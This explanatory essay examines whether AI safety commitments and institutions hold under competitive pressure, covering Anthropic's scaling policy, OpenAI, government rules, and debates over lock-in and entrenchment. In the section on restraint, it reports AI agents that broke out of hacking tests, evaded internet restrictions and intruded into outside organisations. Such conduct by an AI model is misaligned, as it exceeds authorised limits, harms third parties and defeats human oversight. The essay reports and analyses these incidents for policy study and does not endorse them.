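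Foragers left no written records, and in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi calls this account plausible but doesn't claim that anyone has proved it. He is concerned with what he calls an evolutionary future, one that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen in advance, though it need not be bad.

### What competition corrects, and what survives it

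Competition also exposes mistakes. East Germans could see on West German television that another system gave its citizens more, and a firm that ignores a defect may lose its customers to one that fixes it. Carmakers advertise how safe their cars are. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI safety is often hard to separate from quality, so fierce competition should lead firms to prevent many kinds of accident. However, it finds that they neglect catastrophic risks. That makes sense because customers can leave a chatbot that keeps inventing facts, but they can't take their business elsewhere after a disaster that harms everyone.

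Many costly practices survive competition as well. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and cheap energy would help their economies. Constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries without being the most profitable arrangements. He gives two reasons why such practices might not last. People now live far above subsistence, so they can keep up unprofitable practices, but growth may eventually slow while population catches up. Technology also currently changes so fast that competition has little time to weed out practices that suit each stage poorly, and it would have more time if change slowed.

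Both reasons concern a distant future, and the one about population is uncertain. Some people expect groups that have many children to make up an ever larger share of humanity, but Assadi calls the question open. The surviving practices weaken the case for binding at once against every competitive pressure, but they do less to ease the narrower worry about a race in which one mistake cannot be undone.

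### Could anything prevent an unchosen future?

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could in principle stop competition from settling humanity's future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination could let separate states or groups do the same by agreement. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day, and they policed the system themselves. A strong defensive advantage would let a group safely ignore its competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands could keep foraging because farmers could not yet reach them by sea.

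He then turns the argument into a calculation. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three conditions are missing, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither).

With invented values of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, the result is about 0.39. Assadi adds that anyone who expects an earlier extinction or a seizure of power by AI should reduce this figure accordingly. If the chance of either is 0.2, it falls to about 0.31.

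He concludes that someone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one condition will hold. A person who gives each of the three conditions a 60 per cent chance can reach that confidence if the conditions are independent, because the chance that all three fail is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064. But the failure of one condition may make the others more likely to fail. The distrust that prevents a world government would probably hinder treaties too, so someone who gives the first condition a 0.4 chance of failing might reasonably give the next two 0.7 and 0.8, which raises the result to about 0.22. The calculation also assumes that competition always wins when nothing stops it. If practices that put people at a competitive disadvantage would survive in half of those worlds, the figure halves.

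Assadi doubts that people can do much about competition. He measures a problem's tractability by how much the best realistic effort would reduce its probability. If competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to resist it may not achieve much either.

He also warns that some remedies are dangerous. A world government could become a worldwide tyranny, and he quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that such a regime might be unusually stable. With no outside world, its rulers would have no direct evidence that people could live better, and the regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone. It would have removed competition, which erodes values but also exposes mistakes. Assadi suggests that promoting coordination among separate states may be more promising. People living under a treaty can still compare member states, and a state that thinks the treaty is mistaken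 can give notice and leave. The remaining states would then face the same choice as the careful developer.

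## Have AI safety commitments and institutions held under competitive pressure?

In September 2023 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, voluntarily published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy included a promise to hold back more powerful models until the company had safeguards to match them. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. Other AI companies and several governments also adopted limits in those years and have since loosened many of them. Yet in the second half of 2026 Anthropic and its rival OpenAI repeatedly stopped work that no outside rule required them to stop.

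### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels and pledged that if a model became dangerous enough, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, the company would reach the next level before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

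Anthropic could also cancel the pledge. The chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees. This is close to Schelling's private vow, except that employees, customers and critics were watching, and their disapproval was the only penalty for cancelling.

Anthropic often used its power to amend the policy, issuing nine versions by July 2026. Some early changes eased requirements that had begun to constrain it. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The new version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, which the company said would prevent rushed work. In May 2025, eight days before first activating its third level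 of security, it decided that this level need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It explained that few employees could carry out such a theft, so they hardly affected the risk. Each change is defensible, but Anthropic was setting the standard it had to meet.

Anthropic also gave itself more room to loosen its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The 2023 version allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The 2024 version added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general duty to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI call this version the policy's most significant update.

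Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the new version. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved slowly, and Washington had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Third, no company could meet the highest levels alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states' spies as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

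Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the same argument as the two-developer example. It warns that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told *Time* magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

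Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had long promoted if-then commitments, defended the change on the forum LessWrong in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that employees had told them exactly that more than a dozen times, and argued that nobody has committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another said that people had relied on the pledge when choosing careers.

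Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and such commitments to work by leading to government action. His earlier writing had suggested escape clauses for when a less careful rival was about to build a more capable model. His reply fairly describes his own position, but Anthropic's escape clause was much less prominent than its promise, and employees evidently described the policy to outsiders in stronger terms.

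The pledge had some effect while it lasted. To comply with it, Anthropic built filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and found the burden manageable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. But the pledge was never tested in the situation where it would have mattered most, when a careful developer pauses while others race ahead. Anthropic itself says this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic dropped the pledge before facing that situation because it expected competitors to overtake it.

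Cancelling the pledge may also make rivals less likely to believe Anthropic's later promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting AI companies' safety promises at all.

### The promises that replaced it

Anthropic now makes its firmest promises conditional on what its competitors do. These promises cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a comparable cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such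 a model can make that argument, it promises to match their precautions, and to delay if it has to. If a single competitor is better at reducing some risk at a similar cost, Anthropic promises a serious effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay.

This differs from the conditional promise in the two-developer example, in which the developer is careful unless it sees its rival hurrying. Unless Anthropic is clearly ahead, it owes a pause only if it has strong evidence that every competitor at its level is careful. Suppose it is level with four rivals, all of them careful, and has an 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each, independently of the others. Its chance of getting that evidence about all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. In the other 59 per cent of cases, Anthropic would owe no pause even though all five companies are careful. It also owes no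 pause if three rivals are careful and one is reckless.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. It also says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and an April 2026 revision clarified that it remains free to do so. But a company can pause without a policy, so this clarification does not make the commitment more binding.

The new policy relies more on publicity. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters and comparing the results with those of outside bounty hunters. This is progress, although Anthropic judged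 the result itself. Meeting the goal took engineering effort but did not require the company to hold back a product, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic would keep to a public target that conflicted with a launch.

### Bodies with power over a company

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets out the safeguards the company must have before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. It also lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are better than an unconditional right to withdraw, and the announcement would at least alert outsiders. But OpenAI itself decides whether it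 has met them. If two companies adopted the same clause, each could also use the other's latest adjustment to justify its next one.

Companies sometimes fail to keep AI safety commitments without formally changing them. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. In February 2025, Google formally dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, with two executives citing global competition for leadership in AI.

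A company can bind itself more tightly by giving someone else power over it. OpenAI began as a charity, and when it set up a business in 2019, the charity's board kept control. In November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but little of the company would have remained if they had stood by their decision.

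In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the charity give up control of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, could have challenged the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the charity in control. The restructuring of October 2025 gave the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. It also removed the cap on investors' profits. On safety and security questions the directors must consider the charity's mission and not the shareholders' returns. The charity kept control because public officials had their own legal duty to defend it, much as the army holds Schelling's recruit to his enlistment. But officials can't make the foundation use its power, and the events of 2023 may discourage directors from using it.

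Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has not had a comparable test. Under the arrangement the company described in 2023, trustees with no financial stake choose a growing share of the board, up to a majority, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trustees had a right to be heard about the February 2026 rewrite but could not veto it. Two months later Anthropic gave them further powers, including the right to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. If the shareholders' power to override the trust survived the listing, investors who bought shares for the return now hold part of that power.

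### What governments did

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety test results. An executive order binds a president's officials, but the next president can revoke it. Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing Biden's order, and revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

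The US AI Safety Institute, which tested new models under voluntary agreements, held up a little better. No statute protected it, but in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead of closing it. The center would test for dangers to national security, assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome regulation abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had too long been used as a pretext for regulation and censorship. The testers kept their jobs under a government hostile to the institute's original purpose, partly because testing for cyberattacks and weapons served its new purpose. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, although the government had not changed.

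The European Union postponed some of the duties in its AI Act before they took effect. Amending the Act required a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states, which took about eight months. The duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law entered into force six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Most of those duties now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. The duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which bear more directly on catastrophic risk, have applied since August 2025.

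American states have moved the other way, in modest steps. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, but a year later he signed a milder one. Since January 2026 the law has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents. A company may still rewrite its plan, but it must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. The state can fine a company for breaking the plan in force, so the company's promise to itself becomes enforceable by someone else until the company openly changes it.

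Companies can limit even that effect by promising less. Anthropic complies with the California law through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has written one submission for the law and another "for real". New York's legislature voted in 2025 to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor insisted on a version closer to California's law, and that version takes effect in January 2027.

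Congress could override all of this. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, broad enough to threaten an Illinois rule against discriminatory AI in hiring. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to one. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. At the end of November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called federal override "hotly debated" and argued that any federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed.

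Trump has also accepted some limits, but they are voluntary and no court can enforce them. In September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

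| Binding | Who can undo it | Time and cost of undoing it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge (2023) | Its board, after consulting the trust | One decision, at a cost in reputation | Withdrawn after 29 months |
| OpenAI's release safeguards (2025) | OpenAI, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | A review and a public announcement | The company wrote the exit in from the start |
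| Charity's control of OpenAI | The charity's board, subject to two attorneys general | Ten months of talks produced a compromise | Control kept, profit cap gone |
| Biden's executive order (2023) | The next president | A signature | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| US AI Safety Institute (2023) | The administration | An announcement | Renamed, with a narrower remit |
| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | Parliament and member states, on a Commission proposal | About eight months | Delayed by a year or more |
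| California's law on large developers (2025) | The state legislature, or Congress | The one full attempt in Congress lost 99 to 1 | In force |
| White House accord (2026) | Any company that signed | Nothing beyond embarrassment | Too new to judge |

Actors that could act alone needed only a single decision to loosen their commitments. The EU needed about eight months and the agreement of several bodies to loosen its rules, and the result was mainly a delay. California's law has faced political opposition, but it has been in force for less than a year and requires much less of companies than Anthropic's pledge did. Because a less demanding commitment is easier to keep, the law's survival so far is weaker evidence that commitments can withstand pressure.

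### Restraint without a binding

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some of its training and moved resources to safety. The main pause lasted two weeks. In September, after another agent got round its internet restrictions, the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The same month it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

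Anthropic had similar trouble when its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted hacking evaluations by outside partners and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

These pauses are limited evidence that companies can hold back without being bound, because in each case the company's own systems had caused the trouble. A developer whose agents attack other firms may face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop and fix them whatever its rivals are doing. The pauses are much weaker evidence of how companies would handle dangers that fall mainly on others. They were also short, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

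Other causes may partly explain the timing. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) relays a report that Altman had told staff in September about the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. OpenAI was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service. A company with such a shortage gives up less by slowing down, though the shortage doesn't explain why it would shelve a finished model.

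Anthropic's announcement on 30 November is a better test, because no accident forced it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company paused general releases of new advanced models. It delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait fourteen days before using any newly trained model for AI research, to give people time to check it. Amodei said the six-week delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger, and described the delays in launching models as costly.

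Anthropic had been listed for eleven days when it paused the release of its next model, and its value had fallen from a peak of $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its shares jumped after the pause. They should have dropped if investors had thought the pause would hand the market to rivals. One movement in a share price is poor evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else or may have taken the pause as a sign that Anthropic's position was secure enough to pause. But the jump does count against the idea that investors punish every act of restraint.

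Amodei thinks restraint can help a company attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies take much more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. If he is right, competition for staff would encourage safety practices that competition for customers discourages. However, his evidence is his own recollection, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name a safety practice whatever their real reasons.

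In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting outside experts work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI promised to match it. Amodei says that the work has begun. Less than three months after the pledge, Mowshowitz wrote that the companies were letting evaluators in but withholding full access to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, part of the commitment eroded because the companies wanted to keep secrets from rivals, even though nobody was rushing safety tests.

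Both companies have asked for rules that would also bind their competitors. Amodei's essay proposes a federal law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their complaint that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". These requests don't prove that the companies are concerned about safety, because large companies sometimes favour regulation that smaller competitors struggle to afford, but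 a developer that wanted to be careful and feared being overtaken would ask for the same rules.

### Was competition the cause?

Anthropic blamed competition for withdrawing its pledge, including in a statement to *Business Insider*, quoted by Firstpost, that cited "heightened competition" and the lack of regulation. A company's explanation of its own retreat is weak evidence, because blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting to a change of heart or a wish for revenue. The policy that replaced the pledge is more informative. Ambiguous tests would trouble a company with no competitors just as much, and they are a reason to rewrite the thresholds, but not to make the duty to pause depend on having a lead or to end it when the lead disappears. Anthropic kept the duty in a form that applies when competition is weak, as one would expect if competition was the main obstacle.

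Anthropic acted on a forecast of competition, since no rival had yet overtaken it during a pause. Politics affected the forecast because the company had hoped that governments would be helping to impose safeguards on everyone by the time it reached the higher levels. When that hope faded, the same rivalry made the pledge harder to keep. Competition and politics are hard to separate here because only a government could have imposed the binding rules that would have solved the competitive problem.

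Politics explains nearly all of the repeal of the American executive order. The United States was competing with China in AI both before and after the 2024 election, and the order would probably have survived if Biden's party had won. Trump's officials did argue that regulation would make America lose its lead, so rivalry was part of the case for repeal, but the election changed who made the decision. The European delay had more mixed causes. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, which would have justified some postponement regardless, and the Commission also wanted to make European firms more competitive.

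Researchers have begun to study how such commitments weaken, but they have not isolated the cause. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines governance documents, public statements and reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong argues that under pressure to launch, ethics staff can keep their posts but lose influence as their advice becomes optional, reviews get less time, and responsibility is spread across departments. This account is plausible and describes a kind of erosion that changelogs don't record. But all four companies faced intense competition, so he could not compare them with a company under less pressure, and he does not claim that his method can establish causes.

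*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from courts' use of sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of leading developers. It rates each on six criteria, including accountability and whether an outsider could halt the system. Rost describes the developers' commitments as the weakest design of the six. But they also cover the most capable systems, which are the hardest for anyone to oversee, and he acknowledges that six cases cannot show whether the design or the difficulty of oversight explains the ratings. He adds that the commitments are voluntary because the companies designed them that way.

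In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The panel ranked competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, among the five most severe. On average, the specialists gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. The estimate fell below 10 per cent if governments and companies took practical precautions. These forecasts support the worry that competition undermines safety, but they don't measure whether commitments have held. The panel also made them before Anthropic withdrew its pledge and before the pauses of 2026.

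The pauses are evidence that companies can resist competitive pressure. Rivalry between the leading companies was at least as intense in the autumn of 2026 as in February, yet they held back more. The difference was that by then their own models had attacked outsiders and staff were resigning in protest. Belief in a danger can evidently outweigh competition for some weeks. A harder test would be to keep up a costly pause for many months while a rival releases a better model, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet faced that.

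## Would entrenching AI safety institutions keep more futures open, or close them?

A pause that a company can end whenever it likes may not outlast a rival's better model. Some writers on AI therefore want to put a few AI safety institutions beyond the reach of ordinary decisions, as constitutions do with elections. An AI safety institution is a body, law or binding procedure whose job is to test, limit or halt dangerous AI development. The case for entrenching one has four steps:

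1. Competition between companies and states may take away people's power to choose their future, through a disaster, one group's permanent victory or slow value erosion.
2. Commitments that a single company or government can withdraw tend to give way once competition makes them costly.
3. Some permanent outcomes are so bad that people need a safeguard that lasts as long as the danger does.
4. A few institutions that guard against those outcomes should therefore be much harder to undo than ordinary rules.

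The record of AI commitments supports the second step. But the record of constitutions weakens the conclusion, because presidents and governments have often evaded entrenched rules when they badly wanted to. Entrenchment produces delay and publicity more reliably than obedience. That may be enough for a danger that peaks within a few years, but not for one that lasts centuries.

### What lock-in means

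The third step depends on the idea of lock-in. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) say that an important feature of humanity's long-term future becomes locked in if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any serious chance. Human extinction is one example. Another is many independent expeditions leaving for space, if nobody could ever again bring them under a common agreement. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman worry most about global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to leave that range.

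In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on what people are able to do, which requires deciding whose abilities count. An immortal dictator could change his mind any day, so in one sense he has locked nothing in, but nobody should expect him to change it. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their own definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions from the settled view of a thoughtful society that would still listen to a new argument.

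Under this definition, then, lock-in does not always reduce effective choice. A rule that guaranteed free elections for a million years would lock in elections but leave their outcomes open. A rule's effect on choice depends on which feature it fixes and how many others stay open because of it.

### How AI could make a rule last

Past rulers could lock in very little. Finnveden and colleagues list the causes, including foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies that favoured other values, and rebellion. They argue that AGI could remove these causes, because AI systems need not age, and engineers can copy them and keep their instructions free of errors.

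*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, describes how a dominant power could use AI to enforce a constitution. The power would build an AI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, and would make the police and military machines obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AI in many places and periodically reload the original to check that its successors have not drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's machines were loyal to the treaty.

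Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They claim only that this is feasible, and they discuss briefly whether anybody would want to do it. Their claim also assumes that engineers will have learned to give AI systems the intended goals, which is still an unsolved problem. If engineers never solve it and keep building stronger systems anyway, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems that nobody controls to end up in charge.

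### Locking in the prevention of lock-in

If a civilisation has a fixed chance each year of entering a state that nobody will leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. A yearly chance of one in a thousand adds up to about 63 per cent over a thousand years. Keeping the future open therefore requires something that keeps lowering the yearly chance of a bad permanent outcome.

In a footnote that Finnveden and colleagues cite, Ord suggested the principle of locking in the minimisation of lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) quotes a passage in which MacAskill calls the same idea the lock-in paradox and writes that people have to fix some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough fixing of values.

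Finnveden and colleagues think it could plausibly be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A body that polices dangerous AI might then withstand a coup, a lobbying campaign or a foreign threat, while a proper vote could still change it. A constitution with a workable amendment rule already attempts something similar, but AI might make the rule hold even against people willing to break it.

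The drafters would still have to decide whose endorsement counts. Voting and moral reflection can lead to different conclusions, for example if a majority votes to end a public debate that has begun to embarrass it. Drafters who allow change through either process must also specify which one prevails, and their choice will constrain later generations.

In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, the philosopher Schliesser (2023) argues that MacAskill and the movement around him presume to act as humanity's partial legislator without the consent of the living, let alone of future people. He accepts that MacAskill means well in wanting open-minded and morally exploratory values to guide the future. But Schliesser thinks taking moral disagreement seriously means tolerating people who are closed-minded and averse to moral risk.

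Supporters can reply that nobody consented to an AI race either, and that a body created by an elected legislature has more legitimacy than whichever company wins. This is a good defense of a national law but a weaker defense of a global rule, because many of the governments that would sign a treaty are not elected.

### From ten years to permanence

MacAskill's strongest argument against entrenchment is that temporary entrenchment can be extended repeatedly. Suppose that the leaders of a world government can entrench themselves for only ten years. During those years they may find ways to hold on for another twenty, and during those twenty, for another forty. He calls the point at which this becomes possible "lock-in escape velocity".

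An invented example shows how much the lengthening stages matter. Suppose an institution has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each stage, and the stages last 10, 20, 40 and 80 years. It has a 66 per cent chance of surviving all 150 years. An institution with a 10 per cent chance of falling in every decade would have only a 21 per cent chance. If the first institution's chance of falling also halves from each stage to the next, its chance of lasting for ever is about 81 per cent.

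An institution can come to control more the longer it lasts. A group might secure only its own position at first and lock in particular laws later, or the world might commit to a few minimal moral norms that lead step by step to many more. MacAskill doubts that those in charge would choose to stop. Staying in power helps people protect whatever they value, and giving it up can seem reckless if a fascist movement might take over. The staff of a safety agency would have an especially good reason to keep power, because the danger they guard against may be real.

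Finnveden and colleagues add that early stability makes later stability easier to achieve. A government does not need to commit all the resources at the start, have all the technology, or decide what it ultimately wants to lock in. Some of the largest requirements are roughly the same however long the stability lasts, such as central enforcement of international agreements and continuous checks on the AI systems that run essential services. Once a government has these systems in place, lasting ten or a hundred times longer may take few extra resources. A serious safety regime would need much the same systems.

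The usual reply is to give the institution an end date. In an essay on slowing AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, suggests sunset clauses, publication requirements and oversight divided among several independent bodies. MacAskill himself accepts the principle, and the table of contents for Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes his essay, lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open.

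A sunset clause interrupts the sequence only if the people who decide on renewal are still free to refuse. Even then they may renew, as Congress did with most of the Patriot Act's expiring powers. An agency that controls what legislators know about the danger would win renewal more easily, so a sunset clause protects people much better if somebody outside the agency can see the same evidence.

### Rules without slack

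Human enforcement leaves room to reconsider a rule, because officials can refuse orders, juries can acquit, and judges can reinterpret old wording. An AI that enforced the drafters' intentions exactly would leave no such room unless the drafters had asked for it.

Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution of this kind might handle doubt among its own systems. It could put a hard case to a fresh copy of the original system, or give several copies different information and take a majority vote. If certain experiences made its systems question the founding principles, a conservative institution could keep them from having those experiences. At the extreme, it would halt progress in philosophy, which Finnveden and colleagues hope few institutions would do. Such an institution would deliberately give up its option value, because it would treat learning as a fault to correct.

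Supporters of strict enforcement can answer that loose enforcement also helps rulers, as it helped presidents whose friendly courts reinterpreted their term limits. AI systems could also restrain the people who command them. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

The danger of exact enforcement depends on the rule. "Hold an election at least every five years" will still need little interpretation in two centuries, and a machine that enforced it exactly would protect later majorities. But "Do not build dangerous AI" needs interpretation every few months, and a machine that permanently applied the 2027 understanding of that rule would prevent people from acting on anything they learned afterwards.

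### Who would control the institution?

Entrenchment protects an institution's powers for whoever later acquires them. In *Locked Down*, an essay from the summer of 2026, Leicht expects the American government to take more and more control of advanced AI on national security grounds, and thinks much of that control will last. He reports that the administration has already stopped Anthropic from widening access to one of its programmes, told OpenAI to hold back a series of models, and used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for a time. An executive order then gave the National Security Agency a central part in deciding which models concern national security. Each step answered a real risk, and Leicht thinks many observers will applaud each one without noticing that government control is growing.

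He also thinks this kind of control could entrench itself, unlike earlier attempts to control knowledge. A ruler could not use a printing press to stop other people from printing, but a government with the most advanced AI could use it to watch competing developers, monitor chip production and use, and widen its lead. Secrecy would add to the effect, because agencies that hold classified evidence can argue that only they are competent to act on it.

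Leading companies could capture an institution more quietly. They employ most of the experts, know their own systems best, and can afford to meet requirements that would ruin a small competitor. Leicht also describes a growing mutual dependence, in which the government needs the companies for its strategic lead and the companies accept its control to keep competing. Under those conditions, an evaluator might be strict with newcomers and lenient with the two or three firms the government depends on.

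Leicht still thinks governments should be involved, because he regards the security risks as real. He wants to divide control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and Congress, and between government and outside evaluators. He would also rather Congress pass an imperfect law soon than wait for a crisis, because laws written in a crisis tend to give the executive more power.

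### Rules written too early

A rule may also be bad because its drafters did not understand the technology. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping in the US. The personal computer soon made most of the Act obsolete.

Their AI example is the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier research, but a law that looked only at training costs would have missed a model it was presumably meant to cover. Changing the threshold would have required a new bill, and it would have taken much longer if the threshold had been in a constitution or treaty.

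Supporters of entrenchment don't have to defend thresholds like these. They can entrench the body and let it set the definitions, as Winter and Bullock recommend for ordinary statutes. But the more freedom an entrenched body has to interpret its rules, the more harm it can do if somebody captures it. No drafting technique removes both this risk and the tendency of precise rules to go out of date.

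### Is the fear of lock-in exaggerated?

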